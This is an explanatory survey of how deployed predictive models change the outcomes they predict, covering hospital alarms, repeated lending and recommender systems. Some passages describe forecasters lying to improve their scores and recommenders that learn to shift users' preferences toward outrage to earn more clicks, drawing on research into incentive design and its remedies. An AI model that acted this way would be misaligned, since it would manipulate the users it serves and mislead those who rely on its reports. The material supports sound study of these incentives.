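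Hospitals seldom meet these assumptions. If doctors previously treated some patients in each group, deployment can help one group and harm the other, and the change in AUC no longer shows the overall effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues offer the table as a check on models that hospitals have already deployed without proper testing, and don't recommend it for evaluating new ones. In their simulations, harmful models could raise the AUC by more than 0.1 even when treatment effects weren't extreme.

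### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration measures whether predicted risks match observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, about 30 per cent should have the outcome. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check shows harm that is not visible in the AUC, because the model still predicts 50 per cent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30 per cent survive.

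van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for their setting. Suppose a model is calibrated on historical data, and the new policy treats only one of the two groups. The model stays calibrated after deployment if and only if, for each group, either treatment did not change or treatment has no effect on the outcome. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions.

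This conclusion is too strong, because Y may not cover everything that matters to patients. Suppose the cancer centre predicts death and gives radiotherapy only to patients at high risk. Patients with fast-growing tumours still get radiotherapy, while the others stop getting a treatment that had no effect on their survival. Survival stays at 50 and 70 per cent, and the model remains calibrated. But half of the patients avoid the side effects of radiotherapy, as the centre intended.

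The theorem is still a reason for a hospital not to treat lasting calibration as proof of success. Miscalibration is also easier to interpret than a change in AUC. If a model was calibrated on historical data and nothing else has changed, survival below the predictions means the new policy harmed patients, and survival above them means it helped. In practice, something else has often changed, such as staffing or another treatment. With many features, harm to some patients can also cancel out benefits to others with the same predicted risk.

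### Predicting the outcome of each treatment

If a prediction changes the outcome it predicts, every possible prediction may be wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers introduce social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half. The example assumes that distancing always prevents many infections and that they always occur without it. Every forecast is then wrong, because a forecast above one half leads to few infections and any other forecast leads to many.

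The abrupt response rules out a correct forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work from the 1950s by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, who showed that a correct public prediction exists whenever the outcome depends continuously on the prediction. If policymakers introduced distancing with a probability equal to the forecast, a forecast of one half would be correct. Clinical thresholds produce the same kind of abrupt response as in the Covid example.

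Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting the outcome separately for each action. For example, the forecast "many infections without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever policymakers do. They prove that a causal graph guarantees a correct conditional forecast exactly when the action separates the forecast from the outcome. This holds if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and nothing unobserved affects both the action and the outcome.

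For a patient, this means predicting the risk both with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues call this "prediction under intervention" and recommend such models as one remedy for feedback loops in intensive care. A hospital that retrained the alarm in this form would learn that treated patients do well, and would no longer mistake the benefit of treatment for low risk.

This doesn't remove the need for data on both options. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right for the actions people take, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right for the actions they don't take. If doctors always treat high-risk patients, the data from retraining can only show whether forecasts for those patients are observationally correct.

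Rewarding forecasters for accuracy can also encourage them to lie. Suppose treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 25 per cent, and doctors choose the treatment with the higher predicted cure rate. The Brier score penalises the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. An honest forecaster leads doctors to choose A and receives an average penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely predicts 20 per cent for A leads them to choose B, and the average penalty drops to 0.19 because B's results are easier to predict. Nobody discovers that the prediction for A was false, because doctors never use A.

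Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even when the action separates the forecast from the outcome. They offer two remedies. The first rewards the forecaster mainly for good patient outcomes, with an accuracy bonus too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending. The second subtracts the unavoidable uncertainty, estimated from repeated cases, from the penalty. Honest forecasts for A and B would then both have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster would gain nothing by steering doctors towards B. But if doctors never used A, the false report about A would also have an expected penalty of zero, so the forecaster would still have no reason to prefer the honest report.

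### What deployed models have shown

Randomising the deployment indicator is the most direct way to measure the deployment effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster-randomised trials, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others don't. The difference in average patient outcomes between the two groups is the effect of access. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is weaker, because outcomes may have been changing anyway. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour trials but warn that planning, running and publishing one can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

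A trial of a treatment can also help a hospital evaluate a model's predictions. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) considers hospitals that offer follow-up phone calls to patients who score above 10 on a readmission index. If a hospital runs a randomised trial of the calls, it can use the control group to get an unbiased estimate of how well a new model predicts readmission without them. Using all the hospital's records would bias the estimate, because the calls prevent some readmissions. Reweighting the untreated patients wouldn't correct this, because everyone above the cut-off gets a call.

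Using only the control group discards the data from treated patients, but averaging the AUCs of the two groups can favour the wrong model. A model that accurately identifies the patients whom the calls help most looks worse in the treated group, because those patients stay out of hospital. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens correct for this by reweighting treated patients to resemble those who would or would not have had the outcome without treatment. They tested the method on synthetic data and on real data that included 15,806 urine samples from patients with urinary infections. Laboratory tests had measured each infection's resistance to several antibiotics, so the researchers knew what would have happened under either of the two drugs they compared. Their method chose the better model more often than evaluation on the control group alone did.

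Evidence that deployed models change patients' outcomes is thin. Balcarcel and colleagues write that few intensive-care models have improved outcomes, and their own examples of feedback loops are hypothetical. Boeken and colleagues' 2024 paper cites a review of medical AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2015 and 2020, which found hardly any evaluations after deployment. The gap has not closed since. An October 2026 editorial, *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice*, notes that most articles in its collection stopped short of prospective trials or shadow testing, in which a model runs without influencing care. (Field experiments on school early-warning scores, a later case, test a similar arrow.)

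Studies of deployed models mostly report accuracy, which is hard to interpret when predictions affect outcomes. For example, *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) reports that an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used, found an AUC of 0.63 at one academic centre. The model missed two thirds of patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18 per cent of hospital stays. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC after deployment could partly reflect successful treatment.

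That explanation would require the alerts to have had a very large effect. Suppose the model would have flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases if nobody had acted on its alerts. For this share to fall to a third, doctors would have had to prevent two thirds of the cases among flagged patients. Poor prediction is probably the main reason for the result.

More recent studies leave the same ambiguity. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) measured accuracy at several US health systems immediately after each introduced the new model. The results show how the model performs in use, but if clinicians were already acting on its scores, the results also reflect the effects of treatment.

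*Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) tested a model that predicts death after surgery in live use. The model's AUC fell modestly, and clinicians recorded some interventions they made because of its predictions. The AUC could have fallen because these interventions saved lives, but it could also have fallen because the original data included outpatients and the new data covered only inpatients.

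*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), a study of the US Veterans Health Administration, attributes declining accuracy mainly to changes in patient characteristics and in how common the outcome is. An outcome can become rarer for reasons unrelated to the model or because staff used its predictions to prevent it. Recording every prediction and the treatment that followed would help distinguish these explanations.

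## Repeated credit decisions: effects on an unobserved status

A loan decision can change the same person's next application. Someone who borrows and repays may apply again with a better credit score, while someone who was turned down may be in a worse financial position. To show this, the graph has a separate node for each variable in each round. Here Ŷₜ is the lender's decision in round t, 1 for approval and 0 for denial.

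Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, redrew several existing models as graphs of this kind. One is a lending model by Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in which repaying a loan raises a person's score, defaulting lowers it, and denial leaves it unchanged. A person's group, such as race, affects both the first score and the chance of repaying at a given score. Over two rounds, the lender's rule h acts along the path

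$$h\to \hat Y_0\to X_1\to \hat Y_1\to X_2$$

To compare two lending rules, Creager and colleagues replace the equation for Ŷ, leave every other equation alone and simulate the results.

The same method works for other institutions in the graph. In one experiment, a credit bureau that wants to help a disadvantaged minority reports every score below 600 as 600. (The printed formula, min(X, 600), would cap scores at 600, but the text describes a floor and the results match one.) A lender whose threshold for the minority is below 600 then lends to everyone in that group, and the group's average score change gets worse. Elsewhere in the paper, repaying adds 75 points and defaulting subtracts 150, so a loan raises the expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two thirds. An applicant with an even chance would lose 37.5 points on average. Creager and colleagues think a bureau is unlikely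 to adopt this reporting policy, because bureaus profit from accurate scores.

They also ran the model for many rounds with a deliberate error, using the same repayment probabilities for both groups. The error had little effect on the lender's profit but a larger effect on how the groups' scores changed. A lender that judges its model only by profit could therefore miss a mistake that matters to borrowers.

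### An unobserved tier

In Liu and colleagues' model, a loan directly changes the score that the lender sees. In *Tier Balancing*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead model a loan as changing a person's socio-economic status, or *tier*, which the lender can't observe. The tier affects both the recorded features and repayment.

| Node | Meaning | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| A | group, the same in every round | none |
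| Sₜ | tier, above 0 and at most 1, unobserved | group at the start; later the previous tier, decision and true repayment |
| Xₜ | recorded features, such as income | tier, group or both |
| Yₜ | true repayment: whether the person would repay a loan approved in the previous round | tier |
| Rₜ | repayment record, which exists only if the lender approved that loan | true repayment and the previous decision |
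| Ŷₜ | approval or denial | features, group and the model hₜ |
| hₜ | the lender's model | the previous model |

A person's tier is also their probability of repaying. The lender trains its model on the repayment records but doesn't use them as an input to individual decisions, so the graph has no arrow from Rₜ to Ŷₜ.

After each round, the tier changes according to

$$S_{t+1}=\min\Big\{1,\;S_t\big[1+\alpha(2\hat Y_t-1)+\beta(2Y_t-1)\big]\Big\}$$

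Here α is the effect of the decision and β the effect of repayment, and both are below one half. For a tier of 0.5, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the four possible results are:

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 0.5 × 1.3 = 0.65 | 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 |
| Denied | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 |

When α is larger than β, as it is with these numbers, an approved applicant who defaults ends up better off than a denied applicant who would have repaid. Liu and colleagues' model gives the opposite result, because in that model default hurts the borrower and denial changes nothing. The rule also lowers a denied applicant's tier for a default that never happened. Tang and colleagues took the multiplicative form from evolutionary theory and don't estimate α or β from borrowers' histories.

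### Equal tiers as the goal

Most fairness criteria concern the decisions in a single round. For example, they may require equal approval rates. Tang and colleagues instead want the tier to be independent of group after some number of rounds K:

$$S_{t+K}\perp A$$

They prove that one round can't achieve this in general. Their proof compares a person's tier with the tier the same person would have had in the other group. With the numbers above, a round multiplies each tier by 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 or 1.3, so two different tiers become equal only if their ratio equals a ratio of two of these factors. For example, 0.55 × 1.3 and 0.65 × 1.1 are both 0.715. The theorem lists four further exceptions, in which both tiers reach the cap of 1. These require that everyone gets a loan or that everyone would repay, which contradicts the theorem's premise that both decisions and repayment depend on group.

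To define progress towards the goal, let Sₜ(0) and Sₜ(1) be the tiers that one person would have in each group. The average gap is

$$G_t=\mathbb{E}\,\big|S_t(0)-S_t(1)\big|$$

A round brings the goal closer if it reduces G. A gap of zero is a stricter condition than independence, although Tang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. Two groups can have the same distribution of tiers even if every member would have had a different tier in the other group.

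This difference undermines one of their results, that if tiers start out independent of group, equal approval rates keep them independent. Suppose half of each group has a tier of 0.6 and half has 0.4, with α = 0.2 and β = 0. A lender approves the people at 0.6 in one group and the people at 0.4 in the other. Approval rates are equal, but the first group now has tiers of 0.72 and 0.32, while everyone in the second has 0.48. To keep tiers independent of group, the lender must also treat people with the same tier alike.

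### Which lenders reduce the gap

A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly the people who would repay. Its error rates would be equal across groups, which is a common fairness criterion, but Tang and colleagues conclude that such a lender always widens the gap. Suppose a person's tier would be 0.6 in one group and 0.4 in the other, and repayment depends on the same luck in both cases. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the expected tiers after a round are 0.636 and 0.376, so the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.26.

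The expected gap does not always widen, however. If the two tiers are 0.2 and 0.1, it shrinks from 0.10 to 0.088. In 80 per cent of cases this person would default in either group, and denial then lowers both tiers by 30 per cent. The proof omits these cases because it covers only people whose repayment would differ between the groups.

Tang and colleagues' positive result concerns *counterfactually fair* decisions, which would be the same if the person belonged to the other group. They set β to zero and again count only people whose repayment would depend on group. Let q₁ be the share of the population who are such people and get approved, and q₀ the share who are such people and get denied. The gap then changes by

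$$G_{t+1}-G_t=\frac{\alpha}{3}\left[\frac{q_1}{(1+\alpha)^3}-q_0\right]$$

It shrinks if q₁/q₀ is below (1 + α)³, which is 1.728 for α = 0.2. Since α is below one half, it can shrink only if the ratio is below 27/8.

Approval multiplies both of a person's possible tiers by 1.2, which widens the gap between them unless the cap limits the increase. Denial multiplies both by 0.8, which narrows the gap. A lender that denied everyone would therefore satisfy counterfactual fairness and reduce the gap in every round, but everyone would be worse off. For example, tiers of 0.6 and 0.4 would fall to 0.48 and 0.32, shrinking the gap from 0.2 to 0.16. A lender that wants to help the disadvantaged group has to consider the level of the tiers as well as the gap.

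Favouring the disadvantaged group could close this gap without lowering its members' tiers. If the lender approved this person only if they belonged to the worse-off group, both tiers would become 0.48, but counterfactual fairness forbids that. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) describes an earlier finding of the same conflict, that banning direct effects of group membership on decisions could hinder long-term fairness. Its own analysis suggests that another short-term criterion, benefit fairness, need not conflict with the long-term goal.

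Both of Tang and colleagues' results on the gap also assume that the pairs of possible tiers are spread evenly within each of two ranges, one where the first tier is higher and one where the second is. This fits poorly with their repayment rule, under which people who would repay should mostly have high tiers. A round of lending also generally makes the spread uneven, so the theorems can't simply be applied again in the next round.

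### Twenty rounds of simulated lending

Tang and colleagues simulated 20 rounds with a lender that had perfect foresight. They drew the starting tiers from bell-shaped distributions in one run and from uniform distributions in another. The gap between the groups grew in both.

The next simulation used starting tiers for four groups of borrowers from the FICO data in the earlier loan simulations. When a counterfactually fair lender retrained its model after every round, the gap narrowed until about round 12 and then widened again. With a lender that aimed only for accuracy, the gap did not clearly narrow over the 20 rounds.

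The reversal at round 12 is a useful warning, because a lender that stopped checking after ten rounds would have expected further progress. But the reversal is not evidence about real borrowers, because the update rule generated everything after the starting scores. The results also compare the tiers of different groups, rather than comparing each person with a hypothetical version of themselves as the theorems do.

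### What the hidden node changes

Tang and colleagues' graph has no arrow from income to repayment or to the tier, unlike the covariate-shift graph for loan applicants. Editing the income on an application doesn't make someone better able to repay, whereas a rise in tier can increase both income and repayment.

Editing the income figure can still raise the applicant's chance of a high income next year if it leads to a loan. In this model, with a tier of 0.5 and the effects used above, approval leads to an average tier of 0.6 and denial to 0.4, and a higher tier makes a high income more likely.

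The hidden tier also means that a lender can't rely on either of the usual shift assumptions. Suppose half of all applicants have a tier of 0.8 and half have 0.2, and that the tier is also the probability of having a high income. Among people with a high income, 68 per cent would repay. If the lender approves everyone, with α = 0.2 and β = 0, the tiers rise to 0.96 and 0.24, and this share rises to 82 per cent. The share of repayers who have a high income rises by the same amount. Both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) have changed, although the tier affects income and repayment as before. By the separation rule, the distribution of features and repayment given tier and group stays the same, but the lender can't use it directly because it doesn't observe the tier.

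### Repayment records that do not exist

Tang and colleagues prove that among people with the same tier, those with a repayment record repay at the same rate as those without one would. But the records may still not represent all applicants. If the lender in the last example had approved only people with a tier of 0.8, its records would show a repayment rate of 80 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for all applicants.

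True repayment is also hard to interpret for people who were denied. Tang and colleagues define it as whether the person would have repaid if approved, but their model draws it from the person's tier after the denial. For the applicant who started at 0.5, that tier averages 0.4, while approval would have raised it to 0.6. The model therefore understates how many denied applicants would have repaid.

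Missing records matter less if the lender knows how its past decisions depended on recorded variables. Creager and colleagues simulated a lender that approved people with scores above 620, but reversed 10 per cent of its decisions at random so that some low scorers also got loans. They used these records to estimate the profit from other thresholds. A regression on the approved cases did worst at low thresholds, where it had little data. A *doubly robust* estimator, which combines the regression with weights based on how likely each past decision was, had smaller errors. It relies on score and group being the only common causes of the decision and repayment.

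*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that missing records can also hide unfairness. *Equality of opportunity* requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. A lender that checks this only among approved applicants will find an approval rate of 100 per cent in each group, however unfair its decisions are.

Valdrighi and colleagues simulated a lending market. Under four algorithms that relied on data from approved applicants, the true difference between the groups' approval rates was 0.30 to 0.41. Their own method, which predicts the missing outcomes and approves some riskier applicants to check those predictions, reduced the difference to 0.03. It also made less money, growing a starting balance of 1,000 to an average balance of 1,246, compared with about 1,625 for the other four.

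Their graph has no hidden tier. The decision changes the next round's features, but the probability of repayment given features and group stays the same over time, so the method can learn from old records. In Tang and colleagues' graph, that probability can change with every round of lending.

### How far the tier can be tested

Because the tier is a repayment probability, a lender could estimate each group's average tier after receiving a loan by approving applicants at random and recording how many repay. One person's tier is much harder to measure, since each round gives at most one yes-or-no outcome and the tier changes before the next round. Nobody can observe the gap G, because it compares each person with a version of themselves in another group.

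The lender can't tell from repayment records whether loans raise the hidden tier, because applicants who were denied have none. It could instead compare the later features of applicants just above and just below its approval threshold. If a loan raises the tier, all the features that depend on the tier should improve. An increase in income alone would suggest that there are several hidden statuses rather than one. A higher credit score would be weak evidence, because credit files record the loan itself, so a loan can change the score without changing the tier. Representing that effect requires a direct arrow from the decision to the next features, which Tang and colleagues' graph leaves out.

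The paper mentions methods that can recover hidden causes from recorded variables under certain assumptions, but its analysis doesn't use them. It lists the restriction to a single hidden factor as a limitation.

The results also depend on *stationary dynamics*, meaning that the tier affects features and repayment the same way in every round and that α and β never change. Tang and colleagues argue that society changes slowly compared with credit decisions. The assumption is reasonable for a few monthly rounds but less so for 20 annual ones, which could include a recession. As a partial remedy, *FairSense* (2025) proposes simulating a system under many settings before deployment to find which assumptions affect long-term fairness most.

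Finally, in the model, the same people apply in every round. Tang and colleagues note that this doesn't suit college admissions, where most people apply once. It is also doubtful for lending, because people may stop applying after a denial. The gap among the remaining applicants could then shrink even though nobody's tier had risen. Creager and colleagues redraw a model by Hashimoto and colleagues (2018) in which people leave after a classifier makes mistakes about them. The groups with the highest error rates shrink, and the classifier's overall accuracy can improve as their members disappear from the data.

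## Recommender systems: effects on users' preferences

In the repeated-lending model, a lender changes an economic status that it can't observe. A recommender system, which chooses the posts or videos that each user sees, may change users' preferences in the same way. Many recommenders also learn from the clicks that follow their choices. If a change in preferences brings more clicks, training can reinforce the choices that caused it. The downstream rule shows which variables a recommender can change, but not which changes raise its reward.

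For one user over two days, with separate nodes for each day as in the lending case, the main paths are

$$h\to\text{today's post}\to\text{today's click}$$

$$\text{today's post}\to\text{tomorrow's preferences}\to\text{tomorrow's click}$$

Today's preferences also affect today's click and tomorrow's preferences, and h affects tomorrow's post, which affects tomorrow's click. The platform records posts and clicks but not preferences. If preferences change, so does the chance that a user with given recorded features clicks on a given post. This change is a concept shift.

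### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph that marks what a system decides and what its designers reward. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) divide the nodes into three kinds: *decision nodes*, whose values the system chooses; *utility nodes*, whose sum it maximises; and *chance nodes*, which are all the other variables and which the paper calls structure nodes.

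A system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting more utility. To define this, let 𝒰 be total utility, and let 𝒰 with the subscript X_d be the utility if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while the system's actual decision determined everything else. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy and some d,

$$\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal U_{X_d}\,]\neq\mathbb{E}[\,\mathcal U\,]$$

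where both averages are conditional on what the system observes. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. A path makes the incentive possible but not certain, because the diagram doesn't show how strong the effects are. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later paper on intention, finds that intention has the same graphical criterion.

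If the designers reward every click, the system can have an incentive to influence the user's preferences, because today's post affects tomorrow's preferences, which affect tomorrow's click. This analysis considers a single decision by fixing the rule for tomorrow's post and letting the system choose only today's.

For example, a user clicks on a news post with probability 0.5 and on an outrage post with probability 0.4. Seeing an outrage post today raises the probability of clicking on one tomorrow to 0.8, while seeing a news post changes neither probability. Tomorrow, the system will show whichever post has the higher expected reward.

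| What the designers reward | News today | Outrage today | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| today's click | 0.5 | 0.4 | news |
| clicks on both days | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 | outrage |
| clicks predicted from the user's original preferences | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | news |

In the second row, the system loses 0.1 clicks today but gains 0.3 tomorrow. If outrage had not changed preferences, it would have brought only 0.9 clicks in total, so the incentive exists under the formal definition.

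The last row shows a redesign that Everitt and colleagues suggest. The system is rewarded for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts, instead of for real clicks. This removes the path from preferences to reward, so the criterion rules out an incentive to change preferences. The system still gains by showing posts that suit the user's original preferences. The predictions must not include the effects of earlier recommendations, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it individually.

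### How the training method can restore the incentive

Rewarding only today's click also removes the path, since tomorrow's preferences can't affect that click. In an early study of this problem, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed that the training method can bring the incentive back. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift is *hidden* if the shift would improve performance but the training method doesn't lead the system to exploit it.

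They built two simple tests in which a program can do better later by doing worse now. One is a version of the prisoner's dilemma that the program plays against its own previous move:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

In one test, cooperating lowers the program's reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point next round, much like showing outrage today. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it passes if it learns to defect. In the other test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction for each is zero, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round.

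Ordinary training almost always produced programs that passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, programs often failed, especially when replacement was frequent, because selection favours programs that benefit from their own earlier moves. In the game, a program that switches to defecting gains half a point once and then gets −0.5 every round. Programs that keep cooperating get 0, so copies of them eventually replace it.

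Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, failed the game by learning to cooperate in 10 of 30 runs without any population. Its current and previous moves were usually the same, so cooperating seemed to bring an immediate reward. These failures occurred only from a specially chosen starting point. Q-learning always learned to defect from other starting points.

Every training method used the same stated reward, so a diagram based only on that reward would have missed the incentive. For population-based training, the diagram also needs a decision node for which programs survive and a utility node for their later scores.

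Krueger and colleagues' remedy, *context swapping*, rotates programs through separate copies of the environment, so that when one program takes a loss, a different program gets the resulting benefit. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen with ordinary training.

They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing a user an article made users of that type more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. Population-based training improved accuracy sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60 per cent accuracy, it caused more shift than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Context swapping did not help here. Because the researchers built the users' responses into the simulation, the results are not evidence that real readers change this way.

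### Estimating preference shifts before deployment

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed predicting how a new recommender would change users' preferences and penalising unwanted changes during the recommender's training. Since nobody can observe preferences, the method starts from a *choice model*, an assumed formula for how likely a user with given preferences is to pick each item on offer. The researchers train a neural network to estimate a user's preferences from past choices, so that the choice model, given those estimates, predicts the user's next choice. The network can then simulate, one step at a time, how the user would respond to a different recommender.

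They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users gradually moved towards preferences that suited the content they expected to see. Users with preferences near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users' preferences there. The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step histories, 7,500 of them for training.

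The researchers scored the items users chose in three ways: by users' current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. Ordinary recommenders maximised only the first score, while penalised ones maximised the sum of all three.

| Recommender | Current | Initial | Natural | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
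| long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| short-term, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term recommender got the most engagement, but users' choices under it had almost no value when judged by their initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this but reduced engagement by 30 per cent, which the paper describes as a slight loss. The penalised system's high sum is unsurprising, since the researchers trained the system to maximise it.

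Those figures depend on knowing exactly how users change. When the researchers instead trained the long-term recommenders on the learned user model, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The learned model estimated 7.17 for the unpenalised system, so a platform relying on that estimate would have underestimated the problem. The model still ranked the penalised systems above the unpenalised ones. Estimates also held up when the choice model was somewhat inaccurate, but with real users nobody could check them against true preferences.

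### No agreed baseline for natural change

Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline was how preferences would develop if users could see and process all available content. They approximated this with random recommendations. But a random feed also influences people. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025), 2 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India received random posts for a month while 6 million kept their personalised feed. The random feed reduced time on the platform by 35 per cent, and the users who had seen the most hateful content reported spending more time on other platforms. Their preferences after a month of random posts would therefore partly reflect what they watched elsewhere.

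Another option, used in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), is to compare a system with one that does nothing, but it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed. Using users' initial preferences as the standard avoids this problem but can lock users into those preferences. If a user is already a conspiracy theorist when the platform measures their preferences, the system will keep showing them conspiracy theories even after they change their mind. The 2024 paper compares eight objectives that differ in whose evaluation counts, such as the user's current, initial or final self. Each could either encourage undesirable influence or be so restrictive that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice.

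### Removing the incentive leaves the effect

In the outrage example, suppose the user's original chance of clicking on outrage is 0.6 instead of 0.4. A system that follows the original preferences will show outrage today, and this will still raise the chance to 0.8. The change doesn't help the system meet its objective, and Everitt and colleagues' definition excludes such side effects. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues uses a broader definition, under which a system has an incentive to influence users whenever every optimal policy changes their preferences relative to doing nothing.

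In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) used Krueger and colleagues' news simulation to test a general version of the redesign. They calculated the reward as if users' preferences had followed a default course, regardless of what the system showed. All three versions they tried slowed the drift in preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. An accurate recommender keeps showing users what they already like, and in this simulation users like a topic more each time they see it. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if preferences are *stable*, meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm.

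Shortening the period over which a system maximises reward has a similar limit. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, turning a user into a conspiracy theorist reduces reward by 100 points at first and adds 100 at every later step, so it increases total reward only if the period is three steps or longer. In another, clickbait increases engagement at first but erodes the user's trust, so only a system that maximises short-term reward uses it.

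### Experiments with real users

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a real feed changes users' political views. The experiment randomly assigned US users of X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on which party they identified with. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect on users' views.

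The accounts people follow help to explain this asymmetry. Starting to use the algorithmic feed made people 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow conservative accounts, and people keep following such accounts after they leave the feed. In the graph, this adds a path from the algorithm through followed accounts to later posts and attitudes. Removing the algorithm doesn't undo its earlier effects along that path.

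Other experiments found little change in attitudes. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues showed people politically slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube and detected no polarising effect. In Kalra's experiment, political attitudes were the same in both groups afterwards, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. However, Kalra switched personalisation off for people who already had it, and the results from X suggest that such a test can miss effects that began when people first used the algorithm.

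Changes in clicks are even harder to interpret. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling users to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent among users who got the campaign, and their overall use stayed higher for weeks after it ended. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much these users already liked celebrity content, and that it kept showing them more of it after their response to the clips corrected the estimate.

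According to this explanation, the campaign changed clicks by changing what the system showed, and preferences stayed the same. Random assignment establishes that the campaign raised use, but the explanation depends on patterns in the platform's logs, which can't fully rule out a change in preferences. Clicks also depend on where a platform places an item, as a search-engine experiment in the next case shows.

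Users may choose their clicks with the recommender in mind. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations so that their preferences don't drift. A platform that treats every skipped video as a sign of dislike would misjudge these users, because they may skip videos they would have enjoyed.

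## Field experiments: which variables moved and by how much

Most of the arrows in the preceding cases are assumptions, and tests of methods built on them mostly used simulated responses. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) directly measured the arrow from a deployed model to the features it uses. They built a phone app, recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and paid them according to how they used their phones.

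The app imitated digital credit, in which a lender scores applicants from their phone records. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had such a loan outstanding at the time. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending, so the app paid people who seemed to have some characteristic, such as a high income. It recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use, including calls, texts, apps and battery level.

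### Paying people to change one behaviour

In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment and didn't have to do anything. In other weeks, the app paid for a single behaviour, for example 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call, up to 250 shillings. (A shilling was worth about one US cent.) The researchers chose the behaviour and the rate at random, and some rates were negative. Participants agreed to take part each week before they saw the offer, so the offer couldn't influence who agreed.

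These random payments reveal what it costs people to change their behaviour. The model has the same quadratic form as in the hiring case. A person with natural behaviour x, facing a rule that pays w for each unit, changes their behaviour to

$$x^*(w)=x+C^{-1}w$$

If changing one behaviour doesn't make another easier or harder, C is diagonal and behaviour k changes by w_k/c_k. Dividing the payment rate by the average change then gives the cost c_k. Paying one more cent per text led people to send about 24.5 more texts a week, which implies a cost of 1/24.5, or about 0.04. The full model, which combines data from all these weeks, gives 0.035.

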